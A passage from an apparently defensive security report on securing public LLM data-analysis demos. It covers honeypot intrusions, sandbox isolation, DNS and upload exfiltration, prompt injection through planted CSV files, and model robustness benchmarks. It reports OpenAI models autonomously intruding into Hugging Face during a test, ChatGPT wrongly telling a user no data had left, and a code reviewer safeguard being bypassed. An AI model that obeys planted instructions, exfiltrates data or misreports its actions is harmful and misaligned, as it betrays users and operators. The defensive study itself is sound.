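Sysdig's record covers two days, but the security company VulnCheck watched its own Langflow decoys for weeks. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) describes two of the intruders.

The first intruder broke into a decoy on 20 May, eight days after VulnCheck put it online. The intruder exploited CVE-2026-5027, a flaw that let an uploaded file land outside its intended folder, then installed remote-access software and added an hourly job to restart a malicious script. On 30 May a program took about 20 seconds to collect the server's credentials and send them to an outside machine. The decoy's log shows a much more extensive attack than The Hacker News (2026) described in June, when it reported that attackers exploiting this flaw seemed so far only to be writing test files.

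The second intruder wanted computing power. They got in on 22 April through CVE-2025-3248, a vulnerability disclosed a year earlier, and left a marker file. Four weeks later they returned to install software for relaying traffic, and on 29 May they started mining cryptocurrency. On 10 June they switched off the decoy server's audit log, which records what programs do. By 25 June they had used the decoy to scan for other targets and connect to another machine.

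VulnCheck had a reason to let its decoy run, but a real operator might have noticed the mining and shut the server down much sooner. Doing so would still not have undone the first intruder's 20-second theft.

Reiter and colleagues counted more than 15,000 successful attacks on VulnCheck's decoys through three Langflow flaws. That count shows heavy automated activity, but it doesn't measure the number of attackers or victims, because one attacker can succeed many times against the same decoy. Both intruders appeared to be after money. Other attackers may have different aims. The Hacker News reports that MuddyWater, a group sponsored by the Iranian state, used another Langflow flaw.

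Attacks sometimes begin months after a flaw is disclosed, so an old demo that has not been attacked yet may still be attacked later. Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* describes a flaw that became public in January 2026. VulnCheck's decoys first recorded attacks on it around the start of September, with more than 50 detections in one morning. No public demonstration code was known for that flaw, which may help explain the delay. Flowise's developers fixed a critical flaw, CVE-2025-59528, in September 2025, and SecurityWeek reported the first known attempts to exploit it more than six months later.

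### A malicious dataset at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an intruder used a dataset to break into Hugging Face. According to the company's disclosure, the intruder got in through two weaknesses in the software that loaded the dataset on a worker machine. This attack is a closer parallel to a poisoned data file than the Langflow attacks, which used specially written web requests.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a technical timeline. According to the security company Elastic, the first of the two weaknesses involved HDF5, a file format for large collections of numbers. An HDF5 file can refer to data stored in a separate file. The attacker's file pointed to files on the worker, which returned their contents as though they were part of the dataset. This exposed the worker's source code and the secrets in its environment variables.

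The second weakness let the attacker run code. Hugging Face's loader used Jinja2, a tool that fills in text templates and can evaluate expressions inside them. The attacker put expressions in the dataset's configuration, and the worker evaluated them. This is a variant of the attack in which a planted value becomes part of a program.

Hugging Face's initial disclosure described the first weakness as a loader that ran remote code, but the later timeline, as Elastic reports it, describes a leak of local files. The later description is more specific, and Hugging Face had had more time to investigate by then.

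Before using either weakness, the attacker tried to make the worker request information from the cloud provider's internal address, where a machine can often obtain credentials. A list of permitted web addresses blocked those requests, so the attacker instead read secrets that were already on the worker.

The worker ran in a container on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. From the container, the attacker could read an access token for the cluster and query its control systems. They then got into the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and used them to enter several internal clusters between about 9 and 13 July. The damage spread widely because a machine that opened strangers' files also gave access to credentials that worked on other systems.

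Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. Elastic reports that, according to the later timeline, the only customer content accessed was in five datasets. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability (SANS Internet Storm Center, *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*).

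Neither weakness depended on the dataset misleading a language model at Hugging Face. A demo that accepts HDF5 files or whole dataset folders might have both weaknesses. Accepting only CSV files, which is also the remedy for malicious pickle files, would avoid both. The demo's operator may have far less to lose than Hugging Face, but the risk still depends on what the program that opens uploads can read and what its credentials give access to.

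### How many servers are exposed

Security companies regularly scan the internet for software with known flaws. A server is reachable if a scanner can connect to it, vulnerable if it runs a flawed version in a way that an attacker can exploit, and compromised only if somebody has actually broken in. The scans of Langflow and Flowise mostly count reachable servers:

| Date | Software | Reachable | Thought to be vulnerable | Compromised |
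|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| May 2025 | Langflow | 1,156 | at least 360 | not counted |
| April 2026 | Flowise | 12,000–15,000 | unclear | not counted |
| June 2026 | Langflow | about 7,000 | not given | not counted |
| August 2026 | Langflow | not given | "hundreds" | not counted |

The 2025 figures come from Censys' *May 7 Advisory* (2025), which explains its method most fully. The company scanned for servers whose responses identified them as Langflow and checked the version number where one was available. Four weeks after CVE-2025-3248 became public, 360 servers appeared to run vulnerable versions and 287 ran the fixed version. The other 509 showed no version number, so the vulnerable share could have been anywhere from 31% to 75%.

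The April 2026 count is from VulnCheck, as reported by SecurityWeek. The June count, which The Hacker News took from Censys data, is about six times the May 2025 count. Some of that rise may reflect better detection of Langflow servers, but the software had clearly spread. Reiter and colleagues' August figure covers servers that were still running and vulnerable. Dividing their "hundreds" by the June total would not give a valid rate, because the two companies used different data and may have checked for different flaws.

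These totals may also include honeypots, since VulnCheck's decoys are real Langflow servers. The scans also miss many of the demos most relevant to this report. A scanner can recognise Langflow by its login page, but a custom page built around LangChain's table agent has no standard sign that it runs code. For those demos, the LLMSmith study's 17 successful attacks on 51 live apps are more informative than any of these scans.

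Attacks on real servers are even harder to count. The security company CrowdSec monitored requests that matched an attack on another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33497, which can expose the key a server uses to sign login tokens. CrowdSec warns that it can't tell from its data whether a request was a scan or an attempted theft, or whether it came from a researcher or a criminal. The data also doesn't show whether the server replied with a real key or an error message. A later scan would count an updated server as patched, but an attacker who had already obtained the key could still use it to forge administrator logins.

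### The missing poisoned CSV

None of these attacks used a poisoned CSV against a public demo, possibly because attackers had easier options. The web request demonstrated in the Langflow advisory worked in all six runs, whereas an instruction in a spreadsheet cell works only if the model reads it, follows it and writes suitable code. An attacker who wants keys from as many servers as possible has good reason to choose the web request. This explanation is weaker for a demo without a flaw like Langflow's, where the question box and the file upload may be the only ways in.

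The record of Langflow attacks offers slightly more direct evidence. By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck had listed 12 Langflow flaws as exploited, not including the one in the CSV agent. CISA's list is less useful here because it contained only six of the 12. But VulnCheck's decoys might have missed attacks on the CSV agent. The decoy that the first intruder entered ran a version with the CSV flaw, but a visitor could have exploited that flaw only if the decoy offered an app containing the agent. An intruder with permission to build such an app would already have had simpler ways to run code.

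Honeypots are even less likely to catch an outsider who plants a file in a public dataset, because no honest visitor will upload that file to a decoy. The researchers would have to upload it themselves.

The operator of a real demo may not notice an attack, because a poisoned CSV is uploaded like any other file and may leave the visible answer unchanged. To reconstruct the attack, the operator would need the uploaded file, the code the model wrote and a record of network connections from the same session. LangChain's table agent does not log its steps by default. A Space may lose its local files when it restarts, and deleting uploads to protect visitors' privacy also deletes the evidence. If planted instructions only change a revenue total, the visitor is harmed but has no reason to report it.

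Hugging Face had an automated system that flagged the intrusion and a log of more than 17,000 events. It also had staff and outside specialists to investigate, and enough computing power to analyze the log with a model on its own machines after commercial models refused the task. A student running a demo on a free account has none of this. If an unexpected bill arrives, the student will probably cancel the key and take the demo down without finding out how the attacker got the key or publishing a report. Companies have more resources but may prefer to keep an embarrassing incident private.

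If, for illustration, one successful attack in a hundred led to a public report, there would be a 60% chance that fifty successful attacks produced no reports. The lack of a known case is therefore evidence against attackers doing this on a huge scale, but dozens of attacks could still have succeeded.

Researchers could get better evidence by running decoy demos that have a question box, accept file uploads and log all the generated code. These would record attacks by malicious visitors. To find planted files, the researchers would also have to load datasets that people actually download into the decoys, and ask the questions about totals and averages that honest visitors ask.

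## What sandboxes contain and what they let through

An operator may never notice a poisoned CSV, so the damage depends largely on what the generated code can reach. A sandbox can keep that code away from the host, the machine it runs on, and still let it send a visitor's file to a stranger. Researchers found this weakness in several large commercial code interpreters in 2025 and 2026, including one that protected the host very well.

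### How each kind of isolation works

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls a computer's files, memory and network. To open a file or contact another machine, a program must send the kernel a request called a system call. The kinds of isolation differ mainly in what handles these requests.

| Isolation | What the code shares with the operator's server | What an attacker needs to reach the server |
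|---|---|---|
| Restrictions inside Python | The app's process, files, network and kernel | Anything the restrictions miss |
| Ordinary container | The kernel | A kernel flaw or an unsafe setting |
| Container with gVisor | A small part of the kernel | A flaw in gVisor, and usually another in the kernel |
| Firecracker virtual machine | The hardware and the software that runs virtual machines | A flaw in either |
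| Pyodide in the visitor's browser | Nothing | A flaw in how the server handles the page's requests |

Restrictions inside Python leave the generated code in the same process as the app, so NVIDIA's red team could switch off PandasAI's filter from within. A stricter design leaves the dangerous operations out of the language. Pydantic's *Security Model* describes Monty, an interpreter for code written by language models. Monty has no built-in access to the host, so code can't read a file unless the developer has supplied a function or folder for that purpose. This is much safer than removing names from full Python, but pandas needs full Python and compiled libraries, so a typical CSV demo can't use Monty.

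An ordinary container, such as one made with Docker, gives a group of programs their own view of the files, network and other running programs. It can also cap their memory and processor time, but their system calls still go to the host's kernel. Docker blocks some of Linux's more than 300 system calls by default, but a bug in one of the rest may let a program escape. An operator can also undo the isolation, for example by running the container in privileged mode. Still, a container is much safer than no isolation, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments one confined every successful hijack of DB-GPT.

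gVisor, developed at Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This second kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real one. Many Linux kernel bugs are therefore out of the code's reach. Programs that open many files run more slowly under gVisor, and some don't run at all, but adding up a column of revenue takes about as long as before.

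Firecracker, developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs each sandbox in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel controls only the virtual machine and needs another flaw to reach the host. Firecracker requires virtualisation features in the processor that are unavailable on many cheap rented servers.

### Pyodide in the browser and on the server

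Pyodide is standard Python compiled to WebAssembly, a code format that browsers run inside a fixed block of memory. WebAssembly code can affect things outside that block only by calling functions that the surrounding JavaScript provides. The protection therefore depends on what the JavaScript is allowed to do.

Python code running in a browser is allowed to do very little. Pyodide's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that browsers stop JavaScript from loading files from the visitor's disk. panel-live's *Security Model*, which covers a tool for putting Python apps in web pages, adds that the files Python can access exist only in memory and disappear when the page closes. If a malicious visitor gets the model to write harmful code, the attack affects only their own browser tab.

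On a server, the surrounding JavaScript usually runs in Node.js and has the same access as the app to files, programs and environment variables, as it did in Flowise's CSV agent. In *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, Tokarev and Pearl (2026) tested seven products that used Pyodide to run Python in settings such as spreadsheets, AI agents and desktop apps. The developers of all seven had blocked selected Python features but left available a standard module for calling compiled code, which the researchers used to escape each sandbox.

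Four of the products received CVEs, with scores from 8.3 to 9.9. One was Grist, a spreadsheet program that runs formulas written in Python. NVD's *CVE-2026-24002 Detail* states that "pyodide on node does not have a useful sandbox barrier". Grist 1.7.9 moved Pyodide to Deno, a JavaScript runtime that denies access to files, networks and other programs unless the developer grants it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24002* (2026) lists Grist's existing gVisor sandbox as a workaround for anyone who couldn't update.

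Deno reduces the damage code can do if it escapes Pyodide, but doesn't prevent the escape. Tokarev and Pearl note that Grist's new setup still allowed access to environment variables. Hugging Face's agent library, smolagents, had an optional Pyodide sandbox that ran Deno with permission to start other programs. Hugging Face removed the option in May 2026. In a separate sandbox package for LangChain, the researchers found a way to run commands that Deno's permission for starting programs didn't control, and the maintainers archived the project.

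Operators can't always rely on an old advisory. One example involves Terrarium, the AI company Cohere's sandbox for data analysis and similar work. CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) described a flaw that gave an attacker root inside the surrounding container, along with the container's environment variables and access to other services on its network. The April advisory listed version 1.0.1 as both the patch and the project's final release. In August, Tokarev and Pearl reported that their own sandbox escape still worked in 1.0.1. Because no later release exists, anyone still running that version needs a different sandbox.

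Running Pyodide in the browser protects the server, but an honest visitor can still have data stolen. If they upload a poisoned file, the harmful code runs in the same page as their data. Pyodide can't open ordinary network connections, but it can ask the browser to fetch a web address, and that request can carry data out. Park found that ChatGPT Canvas, which ran Python in the browser, had internet access. An operator can block such requests with the page's content security policy, which lists the addresses the browser may contact.

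The operator's API key must also stay out of the page, because visitors can read everything their browser receives. The page has to send its requests to the operator's server, which adds the key and calls the model. That server should treat the results the browser returns as untrusted text, since a visitor can change them.

Running code in the browser also limits what an agent can do. Anthropic's first data-analysis tool for Claude ran JavaScript in the user's browser. Its replacement runs in a container on a server, where Claude can use shell commands and Python and create files, according to Willison. The browser is probably enough for a demo that only summarises small tables.

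### What isolation must cover besides the host

Running the generated code as a separate program doesn't hide the operator's key, because a new program normally inherits the environment variables of the program that started it. Clearing the variables first is not enough, because on Linux a program can often read the starting environment of other programs under the same account. It is safer to have the web app make all the model calls and to keep the key out of both the container that runs the code and the files used to build that container.

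Code on a rented cloud machine may also get credentials that nobody put in the sandbox, by sending a request to the cloud provider's internal metadata address, as the Hugging Face intruder tried to do. The address may return temporary credentials for the machine's role, which is the set of permissions the machine has in the operator's cloud account.

Unit 42 found that AWS's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for AI agents inside Firecracker, returned its role's credentials in response to a simple request to the metadata address. In February 2026 AWS began requiring newly deployed agents to get a session token first. The token helps against an attacker who can only trick a web app into fetching an address, but an attacker's code already running in the sandbox can request a token too. The operator therefore has to block the metadata address or use a role with almost no permissions.

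A default role can have far more permissions than a demo needs for a task like adding up a visitor's sales figures. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company that tested the same service, found that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read all the files in the account's S3 storage and had full access to its databases and stored passwords.

Files and running programs can also remain after the agent answers a question. Even if each visitor has a separate sandbox, a program left running can interfere with the same visitor's later work. Starting a new container for every piece of generated code prevents this, but the app then has to reload the CSV each time, and the agent loses any variables it calculated earlier. With a small table, this adds perhaps a few seconds per question.

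Sandboxes need caps on memory, processes and running time, because generated code may run a huge join or a job that never ends. A process outside the sandbox should enforce the time limit, since the code may be able to stop or outlive a timer inside. The operator also has to limit how many sandboxes run at once. If each can use 1 GB, a server with 8 GB can safely run perhaps six.

Blocking web traffic from a sandbox may leave the domain name system (DNS) open, which gives code another way to send data out. DNS turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A program sends the name to a resolver, which passes the query to a server run by the domain's owner. If an attacker owns the domain, code in the sandbox can put stolen data in the first part of the name, and the query will carry it to the attacker's server. The server's reply can carry instructions back.

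Sending data out through DNS lookups is slow but often fast enough for an attacker. In BeyondTrust's demonstration, each lookup carried up to 60 characters of encoded data, or 45 bytes. A typical password fits in one lookup, while a one-megabyte CSV file needs about 22,000.

### Tests of commercial code interpreters

In a 2025 study for Trend Micro, Park found that ChatGPT's container was fairly well protected. Generated code ran under an ordinary account and couldn't open the folder containing the web app that passed it instructions. Within those limits, the code could use the operating system freely, so Park's link-changing program could keep running until the session ended.

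TrendAI's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, a shorter version of the study, dates the fix for the spreadsheet error to December 2024 but mentions no fix for the background program. Park recommends disabling or restricting background programs, limiting access to files and the internet, and capping memory, processor use and running time.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how code in ChatGPT's container could send data out through DNS, even though internet access was blocked. An attack began when a user pasted in a malicious prompt, perhaps from a website offering tips for using ChatGPT. The attacker could then receive the user's later messages and the contents of uploaded files.

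The researchers also built a custom GPT that posed as a personal doctor. A test user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results and described symptoms. The GPT gave a normal-looking assessment, while the researchers' server received the patient's name and the assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it hadn't. The researchers think the model didn't recognise the transfer because it assumed the container couldn't send data out.

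The researchers could also use the channel to run commands inside the container, but they did not need to escape it. The container already held both the patient's data and the code that stole it, so stronger protection for the host would not have prevented the theft. OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

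AWS had a similar gap. It advertised its code interpreter's "Sandbox" mode as offering "complete isolation with no external access", but the mode allowed DNS lookups because the service needed them to reach S3. Researchers at BeyondTrust put instructions in a CSV file. If an agent included the file's text in its prompt, the model could write code that contacted the researchers' server through DNS and waited for commands. The researchers used this connection to list the files in a test storage account and copy out sample customer records, keys and revenue figures. They did this without escaping the virtual machine, because the interpreter's own role gave the code access to the storage and the data could leave through DNS.

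BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November, then withdrew it. In December it decided to change the documentation instead of the service, and recommended that customers who needed complete isolation use a different mode, in which they control the network themselves. AWS closed the DNS channel in mid-April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings. Customers who assumed from the name "Sandbox" that their code was isolated were therefore exposed for most of the seven and a half months after the report.

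Anthropic let Claude's code interpreter contact a short list of approved addresses, mainly so that it could install software. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* shows how an attacker could steal data through one of them, Anthropic's own service for developers, which accepts file uploads. Instructions in a malicious document could make Claude save a user's private conversation to a file and upload it to the attacker's account using the attacker's API key. Each upload could hold up to 30 MB.

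Anthropic closed the report within an hour on 25 October 2025 because it considered the issue out of scope for its security programme. Five days later it said this had been a mistake and such reports were in scope. Its documentation already warned of the risk and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected. This advice offers little protection in a demo where the visitor sees only a finished answer. Embrace The Red suggested restricting uploads to the account of the person using Claude, which would have stopped this attack. In January, Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the security company PromptArmor had used the same method against another Anthropic product.

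An approved address can also pass data on to one that isn't approved. Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* on 13 October that the security startup AIR had found such a leak in Vercel Sandbox, another service for running code. Vercel had told AIR it needed time to find a fix. AIR had seen no sign of attackers using the leak but couldn't rule it out.

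A CSV demo can avoid all these network leaks by running its sandbox without network access. The operator can install pandas and a charting library in advance, and the visitor supplies the data. An agent that must fetch web pages or install packages is much harder to protect.

Data can also leak through the demo's web page. Many chat pages format a model's reply and automatically load any images it refers to. If a planted instruction makes the model include an image whose web address contains the visitor's data, the visitor's browser sends that data to the attacker without the sandbox or the host contacting anyone. Displaying replies as plain text or refusing to load images from other sites prevents this.

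### When the sandbox itself fails

People sometimes break out of sandboxes, and whether isolation is still worth the trouble depends on what failed. Most of the findings above came from settings or design choices: a role with too many permissions, open DNS, or a list of approved addresses that included a service that accepted uploads. Operators who run their own sandbox can correct these mistakes, but if the flaw is in the kernel, gVisor or the software that runs virtual machines, they can only install the fix when it arrives.

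*How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) describes gaining root inside the container where Microsoft's Copilot ran Python. Because of a configuration mistake, a script with root privileges looked for a helper program in a folder that ordinary code could write to, so Bernard put a substitute there. Root access turned out to be of little use because the container held no useful files, it blocked outgoing traffic, and every known way of breaking out of it had been patched. Microsoft rated the flaw as moderate and had fixed it by July 2025.

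The next attack on Copilot did reach the host. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026) showed that an attacker could use a malicious document to get from the sandbox to the server underneath. That server had internet access, so the attacker could send prompts into the victim's Copilot session and read the replies, which might draw on the victim's email and files. In *Phantom Keystrokes*, Fiehler (2026) attributes the breakout to a flaw in the surrounding cloud infrastructure. Microsoft received the report on 10 February 2026, fixed part of the problem in March, and fixed the breakout itself (CVE-2026-32193) in mid-April. It paid a $48,000 bounty.

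InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that tests found flaws in ordinary virtual machines too, and that Firecracker contained more but not everything.

These failures show why a demo shouldn't rely on one barrier, but a sandbox is still worth having. Without one, a visitor may be able to steal a key by asking the agent for it. To get past a good sandbox, the visitor needs to exploit a flaw, which may be one that nobody else knows about yet. Someone who has found such a flaw can probably find a more valuable target than a student's sales-chart demo.

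That advantage shrinks once a flaw is public, because anyone can then try it on servers that haven't been updated. New flaws are also getting easier to find. The researcher who found the Terrarium flaw described in the CERT Coordination Center notice used AI to help. Operators should therefore update the host and its sandbox software promptly, and run the demo on a machine that has nothing else worth stealing, so that an attacker who breaks out doesn't find a laboratory's research data there.

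### A configuration for a small CSV demo

Suppose a small demo accepts one CSV file of up to 10 MB, answers questions with pandas, and runs on a rented server with Docker and gVisor. The web app receives the file and calls the model. For each piece of generated code, it puts the code and a copy of the CSV in a new folder, here called `7f3a`, and a small launcher program runs this command:

```bash
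docker run --rm --name job-7f3a \
  --runtime=runsc --network=none \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=64m \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/jobs/7f3a,dst=/job,readonly \
  --user 65534:65534 --cap-drop=ALL \
  --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
  --memory=1g --memory-swap=1g \
  --cpus=1 --pids-limit=128 \
  --log-driver=none \
  csv-runner python /job/run.py
```

Docker has no option for a maximum running time, so the launcher also has to stop the container after 30 seconds. The launcher reads up to 1 MB of what the code prints and returns it to the web app.

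| Setting | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|
| No API key in the container or its files | A visitor steals the operator's access to the model |
| `--network=none` | Code sends data out, including through DNS, collects cloud credentials or attacks internal machines |
| New container for each run, removed by `--rm` | Code reads the last visitor's data, or a background program alters later results |
| Only this job's folder, mounted `readonly` | Code opens or changes other people's uploads |
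| `--read-only`, with 64 MB of temporary space | Code changes the installed software or fills the disk |
| 1 GB of memory and no swap | An enormous join crashes the server |
| One processor and a 30-second limit | A visitor mines cryptocurrency or blocks the demo for hours |
| `--pids-limit=128` | A program starts endless copies of itself |
| Ordinary user, no special privileges | Code gains powers that make a breakout easier |
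| `--runtime=runsc`, which turns on gVisor | Code attacks the host's kernel directly |
| `--log-driver=none` and a 1 MB output limit | Endless printing fills the disk or freezes the page |
| Plain-text answers without outside images | The visitor's browser sends their data to an attacker |

The numbers are starting points that the operator should adjust after trying some ordinary files. The table preview for the model should be generated in the same kind of container, because a malicious file might exploit a bug in the software that opens it. Anyone who controls Docker can usually take over the whole server, so the launcher should accept only a job number from the web app and never let a visitor's text become part of the command.

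Many hosting platforms don't let an app start its own containers. On those platforms, the operator can run the code in the visitor's browser with Pyodide, or pay for a hosted interpreter and turn off its network access.

Before opening the demo, the operator should send harmless test programs straight to the launcher. One should add up a column and succeed. The others should try to look up a domain name, contact the metadata address, print the names of the environment variables, use 2 GB of memory, run for a minute, and find a file left by the previous run. None of these should get anything useful or exceed its limits. Asking the model to write the tests would be less reliable, because it might refuse, and a setting that doesn't work would then go unnoticed.

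## Filters, stronger models and safer agent designs

A sandbox limits what harmful code can do. An operator can also try to keep such code from running by screening what reaches the model, choosing a model that resists planted instructions, reviewing the code the model writes, or designing the agent so that text from a file can't influence which code runs.

These defences work better against a planted file than against a malicious visitor. A planted file can lead the agent to do something the visitor didn't request, and software can look for that mismatch or prevent it. When the visitor writes the malicious request, the operator has to rely on limiting what the code can do.

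### Screening questions and files

The simplest screen is a classifier that rejects questions unrelated to the demo's purpose. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses one for a furniture shop's chatbot. The classifier makes a single decision about each message, so an attacker may get an unrelated request through by putting it in the same message as a furniture question. NVIDIA's red team got past a topic check on its PandasAI tool in much the same way. On a data-analysis demo, the attacker may not need a cover question, because a request to compare the sales table with "the other tables on this machine" already sounds like data analysis.

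Filters also block harmless questions. Suppose a demo receives 1,000 questions a day, one of them malicious, and its filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That is about ten false alarms for every real attack. A stricter filter would catch more attacks but also block more harmless questions.

For files, it makes sense to screen only the text about to reach the model, which is usually much less than the whole table. Anthropic does this in many of its products with "prompt injection probes", which check the results of each action for text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on them. An operator who calls a model directly shouldn't assume this screening is included.

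### How well current models resist planted instructions

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in the content they process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports the results in unusual detail. (By November there was a newer version, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.)

The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. In the 37 scenarios, a successful attack might steal private data, destroy files or send money. The chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

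A model's score can change quickly when the set of attacks changes. At its release, Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Its rate was 4.8% in the September results, but that test included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Gray Swan had also changed how it ran the models.

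An attacker that improves with practice is a harder test. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker called Shade on the test scenarios against older Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer ones. Anthropic used Shade for the coding and computer-use tests below, and attacks developed against an older model for the browser test:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
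|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The safeguards were the probes and, in the browser test, a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. None of the tests involved questions about a CSV file, but the coding tests, where the model did worst, are the closest to a demo that runs Python. Training Shade for longer on more varied attacks raised its success rate from 9% to 57% on the same scenarios.

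Anthropic regards the stronger coding test as highly permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk being detected each time they try. That is a fair point about a company's internal agent, but someone attacking a public demo may be able to read its source code and practise on a private copy, and the live demo may be unmonitored.

The coding figures also combine results from two models. Anthropic's software can send requests that appear to involve hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8, and all the stronger attacker's successes came on requests that Opus 4.8 handled. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without one successful attack, but it might have done worse on the requests sent to Opus 4.8, since the software didn't divide the requests at random. This routing also means that an operator who chooses a model by name may get some answers from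 a different one.

More capable models are also not always more resistant. With reasoning on and no probes, the stronger attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts against Opus 5 but only 19% against Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's mid-range line. Some of the gap may again come from the older model.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October results for GPT-6 Sol, which scored 99.99% for resistance to direct injections and 97.13% for resistance to indirect ones. These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's because the tests differ. The direct score measures resistance to attempts to override higher-ranking instructions, so it is less reassuring for a demo whose operator tells the model to write whatever Python the question needs. A malicious visitor to such a demo may not need to override any instructions.

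The risk of injection also depends on how the framework presents the file to the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists the handling of text pasted into user messages among the behaviours that developers may need to manage. Anyone whose demo pastes a table preview into the visitor's message should test this setup with a harmless planted note.

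### Why the number of attempts matters

By the formula for repeated attempts, 300 independent attempts at a 1% success rate give an attacker about a 95% chance of at least one success. Published results for three Claude models show how far real attempts depart from this calculation:

| Model and test | Success with one attempt | Success with more attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
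| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacks | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | about 6% |

The Decoder reported the 2025 figures for Opus 4.5 in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In every case, more attempts made the attacker much more likely to succeed, though the increase was smaller than the formula predicts.

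One reason is that an average hides differences between targets. An average attack success rate of 1% across 100 demos could mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of success on every demo, or that attempts always succeed on one demo and never on the other 99. After 300 attempts on each demo, the attacker would have broken into about 95 of them in the first case but only one in the second. Shade's results fall between these extremes. The earlier attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its coding attempts against Fable 5.1, yet nine of the 40 scenarios survived all 200 attempts. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the probability of any given scenario surviving would have been less than one in a hundred million.

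The formula also leaves out what a visitor learns from error messages, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. An operator can't tell from a published average whether attacks on their own demo would never succeed or nearly always succeed.

### Reviewing the code before it runs

A planted instruction often leaves a trace in the generated code. If the visitor asked for revenue by region and the program also creates a file called `marker.txt`, a second model that compares the question with the program has a good chance of detecting the extra step. The second model shouldn't see the data file, because the planted instruction could influence it too. The framework should also strip comments from the code before this check, since the first model may have copied them from a cell in the data file.

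Comparing the code with the question doesn't help when a malicious visitor asks for the file, because the code does what the question asked. The reviewer then needs rules that apply whatever the question was, and these are hard to write. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that Android can check an app's permissions when the app requests a protected service. Agents often lack such a boundary, and their individual actions can be too low-level for a sensible rule. For example, a rule about saving files from pandas has the same problem as a blocklist, because the harm depends on the file path, which the code may build only when it runs.

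A person could instead approve each program before it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this impractical for a data agent that writes and revises code many times, and warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions. Visitors who came to a demo because they can't program would struggle to judge whether Python code is safe, and a malicious visitor would approve their own attack.

Automatic reviewers for coding agents are more advanced. In the browser test, probes combined with Anthropic's action classifier stopped every attack on Fable 5.1. But Willison describes an attack, found by Johann Rehberger, on the same kind of safeguard in Claude Code. Rehberger puts its success rate at 80%. In a few runs, the safeguard blocked Claude's attempt to shut down the malicious program.

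### Keeping the file's text away from decisions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, however good its training or filters. They propose restricting the agent so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger any harmful action. Three of their six designs suit a CSV demo, but each makes the agent somewhat less useful.

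**Plan-then-execute.** The model must list its actions before it sees any untrusted data, and the software then blocks any others. For a question about revenue by region, the plan might be to load the table, group it by region, add up the revenue and display the result. A note in the East row can't add a step that creates a file.

The protection depends on how specific the steps are. If one step is "look at the table, then write and run Python", the attacker's note can change the Python without changing the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly point out that even if an agent can only find and move files, a planted instruction could make it move private files to a public drive.

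Precise steps make the agent less flexible. It can't add a step to remove pound signs after finding that the revenue column contains text, or switch columns when the one it chose turns out to be mostly empty.

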